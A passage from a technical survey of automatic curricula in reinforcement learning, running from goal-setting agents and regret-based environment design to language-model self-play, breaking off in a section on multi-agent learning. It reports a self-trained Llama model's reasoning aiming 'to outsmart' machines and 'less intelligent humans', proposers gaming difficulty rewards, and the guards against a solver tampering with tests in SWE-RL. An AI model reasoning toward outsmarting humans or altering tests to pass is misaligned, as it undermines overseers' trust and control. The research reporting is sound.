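*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey of agents that set their own goals, describes intermediate difficulty as a proxy for long-term improvement. The proxy fails when success depends on luck. If the goal is for a tossed coin to land heads, the success rate stays at 0.5, so the goal always counts as intermediate even though the agent cannot get better at it. Florensa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some policy can reliably reach any reachable goal.

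An agent could instead choose goals by learning progress, the change in its success rate. The coin would then score zero, just as television static does under Schmidhuber's progress reward. When Florensa and colleagues tried this criterion on the four-legged robot, it learned about as well as with the band. But measuring progress requires estimating the success rate before and after training on a goal, and estimates from few attempts are very noisy. For a goal with a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two estimates from four attempts each has a standard deviation of 0.35, which would hide an improvement of 0.05. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.025 would take 800 attempts before training and 800 after.

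Predicting progress takes less work than measuring it separately for each goal. A network that predicts success from a description of the goal can pool evidence from similar goals, and the change in its predictions over time gives an estimate of progress. The survey describes a related shortcut for finding goals of intermediate difficulty. Several separately trained value functions tend to give similar estimates for goals that are much too easy or much too hard, so larger differences between their estimates indicate goals in between.

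### Alice and Bob

A second agent can replace the goal generator. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) give one body two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, then hands over control. In the "repeat" version, which requires an environment that can be reset, Bob starts after a reset and has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts from that state and has to undo what Alice did, so actions must be reversible, at least approximately. A repeat task is always possible because Alice has already done it.

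If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B = -c\,t_B, \qquad R_A = c\,\max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $c$ sets the scale. Bob earns more by finishing quickly, and Alice earns more when Bob is slow, but Alice's own steps count against it. If Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ is whatever Alice left of the episode, $t_{\max} - t_A$. Alice's reward for a task that Bob fails is therefore $c\,(t_{\max} - 2t_A)$, or zero if Alice used more than half the episode. With $t_{\max} = 80$ and $c = 1$, four tasks might give:

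| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob does it perfectly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob does it slowly | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Bob fails, short task | 12 | 68 | 56 |
| Bob fails, long task | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Alice does best by setting the shortest task that Bob fails. Once Bob can do that task in 12 steps, it earns Alice nothing, so Alice has to find another.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in simple cases this contest ends with Bob knowing the fastest route between any two states. They assume finitely many states, a separate table entry for each decision, deterministic transitions, starting states that cover the whole environment, and an environment that either resets or is perfectly reversible. Suppose neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Alice must then be earning zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob could be faster at a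 task Alice sets. Bob also can't be slow at a task Alice never sets, because Alice could then earn a positive reward by setting it.

In one experiment, a maze contained a light switch, a key and a door. Alice's early tasks involved no objects, and later ones involved one, then two, then three. When Alice acted at random, its tasks never involved more than one object. The final task was to reach a flag behind the door, and Bob learned it in far fewer episodes than an agent that practised only that task. This comparison leaves out the episodes with Alice, which is reasonable only if external reward is hard to provide and extra time in the environment is easy to get.

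Alice can get stuck on a narrow set of tasks. When the agent was a simulated swimming worm, Alice developed a preferred direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. The reward doesn't encourage variety, because Alice can earn it with one kind of task that Bob fails. The equilibrium argument rules this out by assuming that Alice can switch to any neglected task, but ordinary training changes her policy in small steps, so she may never try one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest using several Alices and discouraging them from adopting the same policy, but did not test this.

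### Self-play with a robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the method to a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. Alice rearranges the objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob must reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Every object must be within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. Alice sets up to five goals per episode, each building on the last.

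Alice earns 1 for a valid goal, meaning that at least one object moved and none fell off the table, and another 5 if Bob fails. She loses 3 if she places an object outside the working area. Bob earns 1 for each object in place and 5 for completing the goal.

This reward gives Alice no reason to prefer the simplest task that Bob fails, yet it worked about as well as a time-based reward like the original method's. Alice's own limits may keep the tasks within Bob's reach, because Alice is also learning and has only 100 steps in the experiments with one or two blocks. After each failure, Bob also gets help by training on a recording of how Alice reached the goal.

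Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on four tasks they had designed by hand: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks. Bob learned all four without training on them directly. An agent that trained on a mixture of the four tasks made no progress, and one with a full set of hand-designed curricula still couldn't lift or stack. But Bob failed all four tasks when he had no recordings of Alice to copy. The agents with hand-designed curricula had no such recordings either, so the recordings may explain much of the difference, and the comparison doesn't show that Alice chose better goals than people did.

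A larger version trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes, using 256 graphics processors for each policy. Bob could then set a table and solve some simple puzzles with objects it had not trained on, but it struggled to trap rolling balls and to stack more than three blocks. All the experiments were simulated, and the method needs resets that a physical table doesn't provide.

Alice and Bob played 20% of their games against earlier versions of each other to reduce forgetting. Bob kept improving against earlier Alices, but the published comparisons don't include training without these games, so it's unclear how much they helped.

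### Obstacle courses that evolve

In the methods so far, goals vary but the environment stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generate the environments as well. Theirs are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, described by numbers such as the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

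1. It makes new courses by randomly altering the numbers of existing ones, using only courses where the paired walker scores at least 200. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and favours courses unlike those it already has.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a walker if another does better.

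The range from 50 to 300 has the same purpose as Goal GAN's band. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230, so a new course can be well beyond the walker's present ability as long as the walker makes some progress on it.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved: one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They used the same learning algorithm and ran the training five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, and the new ones had learned to stop in front of the obstacles. A gradual curriculum leading straight to such courses also failed on many of them, which suggests that detours through other courses helped. However, the comparison favours POET because it had already solved all the test courses.

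### Regret as a measure of difficulty

POET's thresholds are specific to the walker's scoring system, and someone has to choose them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) look for a rule that needs no thresholds. They start with an environment that has free parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and ask how to choose $\theta$ for an agent at its current skill level.

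Choosing $\theta$ at random ignores the agent's skill. An adversary that chooses $\theta$ to minimise the agent's reward soon makes the environment impossible, for example by walling in the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore add another learner. In their method, PAIRED, the agent in training is the protagonist, with policy $\pi^P$, and the other learner is the antagonist, with policy $\pi^A$. The adversary maximises the difference between their returns:

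$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

In their mazes, reaching the goal after $M$ steps out of a maximum of $T$ earns $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, and failing earns 0. With $T = 250$, four mazes might give the following results:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive, after 10 and 12 steps | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.007 |
| Antagonist arrives after 40 steps, protagonist fails | 0.856 | 0 | 0.856 |
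| Antagonist arrives after 150 steps, protagonist fails | 0.460 | 0 | 0.460 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the regret disappears and the adversary must build a harder one. An adversary that only minimised the protagonist's reward would do equally well with any of the last three mazes, including the unsolvable one.

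Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret over all $\theta$ at an equilibrium where no learner can gain by changing its policy alone, and where the antagonist and adversary together are making their best joint response to the protagonist. The antagonist and adversary then act as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the minimax theorem applies. Their result doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium, and they acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

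Minimising worst-case regret can differ from maximising average reward. In an example from the paper, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with a different failure for each policy. The first policy has a lower average than the others, 75 against 80, but its regret is never more than 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in one environment. If 75 counts as success and 0 as failure, minimising worst-case regret selects the only policy that succeeds in all five environments.

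After training, the agents tried new mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one of the hard mazes in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary solved the same two mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

### When regret misleads

PAIRED can only estimate regret, because the antagonist may be far from optimal. If both agents fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it. Luck can also make the estimate too high. Dennis and colleagues run each agent several times per maze and subtract the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best result, which they found less noisy than comparing single runs. But suppose both agents have the same policy, which reaches the goal half the time and earns 1 when it does. With four runs each, the antagonist's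 best result averages 0.94 and the protagonist's mean averages 0.5, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the agents are equally good.

Dennis and colleagues worried that a single antagonist might stop learning, so they tried a population of agents, and also a pair in which the better performer served as the antagonist. Both versions produced simpler mazes than the original single-antagonist version and transferred less well to new mazes. They suggest that the adversary and antagonist need to work together, which is harder when the antagonist keeps changing.

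Even exact regret can be a poor guide, because some of it may be impossible to remove. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. A policy that opens the left door with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ if the prize is on the left and $p$ if it is on the right, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. An adversary that maximises regret will choose the doors over a maze with a regret of 0.3, although the agent can learn something only from the maze. The minimax guarantee also becomes weak, because a policy with a regret of up to 0.5 in every maze would satisfy it. Choosing levels by how much regret falls during training would avoid the doors, but would again require measuring progress, which is difficult.

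### Replaying old levels

The adversary in PAIRED has to learn to build each new kind of level, and this is slow. A simpler option is to generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) gives each level the agent has visited a score for how much it could still teach, and chooses old levels with probability

$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

where $P_S$ favours high scores and $P_C$ favours levels the agent hasn't played recently. The second term is needed because each score dates from the agent's last visit, when its skill was different. It also gives the agent some protection against forgetting. Suppose three levels have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent last played them 2, 5 and 93 episodes ago. If both distributions are simply proportional to these numbers and $\rho = 0.1$, the third level's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. If the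 agent has forgotten how to play it, the next visit will raise its score. (Goal GAN deals with forgetting more directly, by taking a third of its practice goals from a store of old ones.)

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that level replay adapts faster than PAIRED but has no comparable guarantee. To provide one, it changes the algorithm so that the agent trains only on replayed levels and plays new random levels only to score them. At equilibrium, this version minimises worst-case regret, as PAIRED does.

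Recent work on generated worlds still uses level replay. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) scores levels by temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimated return and its target. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) keeps a fixed number of high-scoring levels and chooses among them by score and time since the last visit. The rule for choosing levels has thus changed little since 2020. A level can still score high because of luck, even when the agent has nothing to learn from it, just as television static can earn a high reward when an agent is rewarded for prediction errors.

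### Curricula that distort beliefs

A curriculum can also mislead the agent about how often things happen. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and black ice. Black ice is rare and hard to see, but icy roads are good practice. If the curriculum contains too many of them, the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

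A curriculum that over-represents some values of a parameter biases the agent's beliefs only if the agent can't observe that parameter. The agent then has to act on a belief about the value, and its prior probabilities in effect come from how often each value occurred in training. If the agent can observe the parameter, it can learn a suitable response to each value, and these frequencies matter much less. Goals are usually visible to the agent, so Goal GAN avoids this problem.

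Jiang and colleagues first tested this with a choice between two fruits. The agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct with probability 0.7, and otherwise the banana is. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10, so always choosing the apple earns $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ on average, and always choosing the banana earns $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time. If a curriculum raised the apple's share to 80%, the agent would learn to choose the apple, which is the wrong choice outside training.

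A curriculum that selects levels with high regret makes the frequency of each fruit swing back and forth, which is worse than settling on a wrong frequency. If the agent always chooses bananas, the levels with regret are those where the apple is correct, so the curriculum presents them more often until the agent switches to apples. Levels where the banana is correct then have higher regret, and the curriculum shifts back to them. In the experiment, the frequency of each fruit fluctuated widely under the version of level replay with the minimax guarantee, and the agent did worse than one trained on random levels.

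The simplest remedy is to use the curriculum to set the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit from its true distribution. This gave the best results in the fruit task. But a driver that meets black ice only at its true frequency gets little practice on it.

Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion, then resamples the ice using its true probability given what the car has experienced so far. The agent learns from what happens in this second simulator, so it still practices the difficult situations that ice creates but learns to expect ice as often as it really occurs.

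The drivers trained on simulated race tracks where ice was usually rare, covering about 6% of the road on average, and were tested on Formula 1 tracks. The table gives average returns.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Level replay | Level replay with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
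| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the simpler remedy under normal conditions and did better on very icy tracks, although no method drove well once ice covered most of the road. Uncorrected level replay did worst in every row because it showed the agent too little ice, which is a different reason from the one in the self-driving example. It favored ice-free tracks, probably because they allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. A designer may therefore be unable to predict even which way a curriculum will be biased. SAMPLR avoids the bias only when the designer knows or can estimate the true frequency of ice and has a simulator that can be set to any state.

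## What happens when language models write their own training tasks?

The curricula in the previous section work by choosing goals or adjusting a few numbers, such as the positions of walls in a maze. A language model can create a much wider range of tasks because it can write them in words or code. Usually, the same model writes a problem as the proposer and then attempts it several times as the solver. A checker grades the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer is rewarded for problems of suitable difficulty, much as Alice was rewarded for tasks that Bob found hard.

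After each update, the proposer writes different problems. The solver has also changed, so even an old problem may earn the proposer a different reward. As with self-set goals, this non-stationarity is active. A mistake in one round can also become training material for the next.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds every task from a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the 5 and must predict the 13. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the 13 and must find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it sees a short description and some input-output pairs, and must write a program that also works for pairs it hasn't seen.

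A Python interpreter, not the proposer, produces the output by running the program, so the answer is right even if the model could not have worked it out. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. It stores the rest and later shows the proposer a few of them with an instruction to write something different. The store grew from one program, which returns its input.

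If the solver succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is 0 at a success rate of 0, 0.75 at 0.25, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0 at 1. By this formula, the best problem is one the solver almost never solves. In practice, the system estimates $p$ from a limited number of attempts, and a very hard problem usually yields no successes and so earns a reward of 0. With eight attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is now the true success rate, and it is highest when $p$ is about 0.26.

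Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, rose from 39.8 to 46.8. The average for a version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones were still improving.

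Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.4, keeping 5.6 points of the 7-point gain, although the proposer also changed somewhat because it shares its weights with the solver. The researchers also found disturbing passages in the reasoning of a Llama model they trained, including an aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage doesn't establish that self-play was the cause, but they concluded that these systems still need oversight.

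### R-Zero and majority voting

Most questions can't be answered by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the proposer write mathematics problems in ordinary language and the solver answer each one ten times. They treat the most common answer as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

$$r = 1 - 2\,\bigl|\hat p - \tfrac12\bigr|$$

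minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 0.5 when a quarter of the answers agree and 1 when half do. The solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

This reward can't distinguish a hard problem from a badly worded one. If a question has two reasonable readings and the solver picks between them at random, about half its answers will agree, and the proposer earns nearly the maximum. A measure of intermediate difficulty failed in the same way on the coin toss in the previous section.

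R-Zero worked well for three rounds. According to the paper's results tables, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general ones, though the abstract gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in mathematics. With an untrained proposer, the two models reached only 45.0 and 52.1 in mathematics, so training the proposer mattered more than in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model.

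The gains then reversed. In a separate analysis, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Performance eventually declined at every model size Huang and colleagues tested, though larger models declined later.

The labels got worse as the problems became harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the majority vote was right for 79% of problems in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, with Gemini as the judge, found a steeper fall, from 71% to 42% over four rounds. But bad labels probably don't fully explain why the models got worse. The smallest model got worse in its second round, when 53% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model still improved in its third with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only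 on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

R-Zero normally uses one model to write tasks and another to solve them. When a single model did both, its score peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate in every round than those from separate models. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but it gets its answers from a code interpreter, so the solver's errors can't become labels.

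### Games against a copy

Language models that train by playing games against themselves need neither an answer key nor a proposer, because the rules determine who won and the opponent sets the difficulty. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Training the 4B model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7.

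A model playing against itself can't get far ahead of its opponent, because the opponent improves too. Its win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51–52%. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses in that opponent to exploit.

Self-play could also destroy the reasoning it was meant to improve. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good moves than a win by the second player. When training ignored such differences, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves. Liu, Yu and colleagues prevented this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and role.

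DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on reasoning problems, gained much less, rising from 60.4 to 61.8. The researchers set the limit of 400 steps after analysing when training converged, so further training on these three games may have added little.

### Collapse with and without a checker

Absolute Zero uses its interpreter both to decide which problems enter training and to grade the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these functions separately. Qwen3-4B-Base had to predict the output of Python programs it had written. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The model's predictions earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other predictions for the same program. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple language where every valid expression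 evaluates to a single whole number.

| | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Filter on, reward for true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Filter on, reward for agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Filter off, reward for true output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Filter off, reward for agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

(The ranges cover two ways of rewarding the proposer.)

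Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. On Python, agreement became almost complete while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Ambiguous problems earned more reward because agreeing on them was easiest.

Rewarding the true output didn't help on Python, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run. In the simple language, which has no such programs, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy under this reward. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter. That is true if the goal is for the solver to improve, but in the simple language, rewarding the true output was enough to prevent collapse.

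They also let some failed programs through the filter. Admitting 5% of them hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the gap between agreement and true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, accuracy on the model's own task collapsed to 0.004, but the average over a broader set of tests didn't show the collapse because it was still slightly above its starting value.

Even with the strict filter, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps and slowly until about step 440, then stagnated. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were suitable for training.

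### Hard problems that teach nothing

Even with a perfect checker, a model may write problems that aren't useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They began with 3,323 target theorems, from grade school to university level. In each round, the solver attempted every target eight times, and the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for each target the solver had not yet proved.

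A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write theorems with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The solver could prove more of the practice theorems than before, but this didn't help it prove more of the targets. Training with a proposer that did not see the targets worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

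Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, in which a fixed copy of the model scores each theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the theorems kept a normal form for about 200 rounds. The Guide still depended on people, because the researchers wrote its instructions after inspecting faulty theorems from a long trial run. It had a modest effect on results, raising the estimated share of targets that the solver would eventually prove from 65.5% to 67.1%. The researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

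A simpler way to stop a proposer from exploiting its reward is to keep it fixed instead of training it. According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems. In their own test, a fixed proposer was better than none but worse than a trained one, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the fixed proposer wrote. The solver can also cause training to fail. One common training algorithm made the solver's proofs so uniform that it solved most problems either always or never, and the proposer gets no reward for either.

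Loss of variety in the tasks is hard to detect. *R-Zero* penalises problems that share wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that this penalty misses proposers that return to old topics in later rounds or test the same skill in different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that variety stagnates early, about when the solver's performance levels off, and that standard measures of diversity don't show this. The problem is worse in subjects with no checker, where *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that the proposer has no reliable success rate to aim for and tends towards familiar, tidy tasks.

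Two problems with the same success rate may exercise different skills, so *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward a problem's usefulness directly. The reward depends on whether training on the problem would move the solver's weights in a direction that also helps on a set of reference problems. For coding, the reference problems come from outside the loop and have known solutions.

### Documents, human examples and real software

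Several other methods use material the model did not write. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks, even though they are the same model.

SPICE ran for 640 rounds and kept improving throughout. The solver from round 200 answered 55% of the questions written by the proposer from that round, but 35% of those written by the latest proposer. The latest solver answered 85% of the round-200 questions. This is better evidence of learning than a model's win rate against itself, because one side stays fixed in each comparison. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop with a search engine as its outside source.

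Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add human-labelled problems to R-Zero and call the result R-Few. They use 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 problems (about 2,300 or 11,600). The proposer receives up to five of these as examples before writing its own, and the solver trains on both the human-labelled problems and the proposer's. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

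| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Full human-labelled collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both kinds of outside material helped, and neither was clearly better. The figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from the SPICE paper, so small differences mean little. Yu and colleagues say that R-Few delays R-Zero's plateau but doesn't remove it.

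Software provides both outside material for tasks and an automatic way to check solutions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that plants and repairs bugs in real code repositories. As the proposer, the model works out how to run a program's tests, changes the code so that some of them fail, and then weakens the tests to hide the bug. As the solver, it sees which tests were weakened and has to make the original versions pass.

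A model can cheat in many ways in such a system. The checks confirm that the tests pass before the bug is introduced and fail afterward, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the solver has altered them. It also removes the version history, where the solver could look up the original code.

The model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a copy trained in the same repositories on human-written issue descriptions and tests. This is the most direct evidence here that tasks written by a model can be better training material for it than tasks written by humans.

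It is less clear whether the proposer's reward helped. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as taking the solver's success rate into account. Wei and colleagues suggest that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The proposer's instructions mattered more. When asked only to introduce a bug, it made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced more useful bugs when told to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. Still, continued self-play gave better results than training only on bugs saved from earlier runs.

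### New abilities or better use of old ones?

On one reading, these loops mostly teach a model to make better use of what it learned from human text. Tic-tac-toe contains no algebra, so a model that gets better at mathematics by playing it must have known the mathematics already. The small gain for a model that had already trained on reasoning fits this view. Pu and colleagues' result also fits, because their model's score on Python rose from 0.14 to 0.67 although its reward never compared an answer with the true output.

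Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about "zero" self-play, which uses no outside material. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python but would miss the practical knowledge contained in real software. This argument is strong for knowledge but weaker for skill. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone, and an interpreter can likewise check a model's predictions about an endless supply of programs that the model cannot yet predict correctly.

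The best evidence for new skill is the work on Lean. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in four million attempts, and self-play proved almost 10% of these within eight million attempts. This comparison somewhat favors self-play, because it includes only theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove and gives self-play twice as many attempts. But self-play was also ahead when both methods had the same number of attempts, and its estimated final success rate was 7 percentage points higher.

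Bailey and colleagues also report that their model proved more targets than a related one with 671 billion parameters. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had made about 1,900 attempts per target by then, counting its attempts at practice theorems. The comparison shows how much a small model can gain from practice on a known set of problems, but it does not show that the small model is better at proving theorems in general.

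None of these experiments shows open-ended growth. The loops without outside material levelled off or declined, and their gains seem to come mostly from better use of existing abilities. The Lean and software results probably include some new skill, but both depend on a reliable checker and outside problems or code. The 67.1% estimate for Lean comes from a curve that assumes a ceiling, so it can't show whether one exists. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, and R-Zero's larger models declined later than its smaller ones, so much larger models might keep improving for longer.

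## How can an agent influence opponents that are themselves learning?

When a model plays against a copy of itself, as in SPIRAL, the opponent learns whatever the model learns. More often, the opponent is a separate learner with its own goals. Its behaviour is part of the agent's environment, so the environment changes as the opponent learns.

Take two agents, 1 and 2, and consider the game from agent 1's side. Agent 2 follows a policy $\pi^2$ with parameters $\theta^2$. The next state has probability $T(s'|s,a^1,a^2)$, and agent 1's reward is $R^1(s,a^1,a^2)$, so both depend on both actions. Agent 1 chooses only $a^1$, and the transition probabilities and rewards it faces are averages over what agent 2 might do:

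$$p(s'|s,a^1;\theta^2)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2|s;\theta^2)\,T(s'|s,a^1,a^2)$$

$$r(s,a^1;\theta^2)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2|s;\theta^2)\,R^1(s,a^1,a^2)$$

$T$ and $R^1$ stay the same, but $p$ and $r$ can change whenever $\theta^2$ does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, agent 1's average rewards might be:

| Opponent's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
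|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If learning moves the opponent from the first row to the second, the best move changes from paper to scissors, even though the rules stay the same.

In the terms used earlier, $\theta^2$ is the task variable $z$, and agent 2's learning rule supplies $p(z'|s,a,z)$. Agent 2 learns from games that agent 1 took part in. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) points out that agent 1 can therefore influence how $\theta^2$ changes through its actions in those games. The change is hybrid because agent 1 doesn't control it. It also depends on agent 2's starting policy, rewards and learning rate, and on chance.

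### Cycling and leagues

The simplest approach is to ignore the agent's influence on its opponent, treat the opponent as fixed, and learn the best response to it. In self-play, each new version of an agent trains to beat the last one. If the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. After three rounds of training, the player has returned to its original strategy, even though each version beat the one before.

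*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds when strategies can be ranked from worst to best, but not when they beat one another in a cycle, which is common in games where players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker. *NeuPL* (2022) confirmed in experiments with rock-paper-scissors that self-play goes round the cycle indefinitely.

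One remedy is to keep the old versions and train against all of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a general method of this kind called policy space response oracles, or PSRO. It treats the choice among stored policies as a game in itself and looks for a Nash equilibrium of that game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It then trains a best response to the equilibrium and adds that to the store. In rock-paper-scissors:

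1. The store holds only rock, so the best response is paper.
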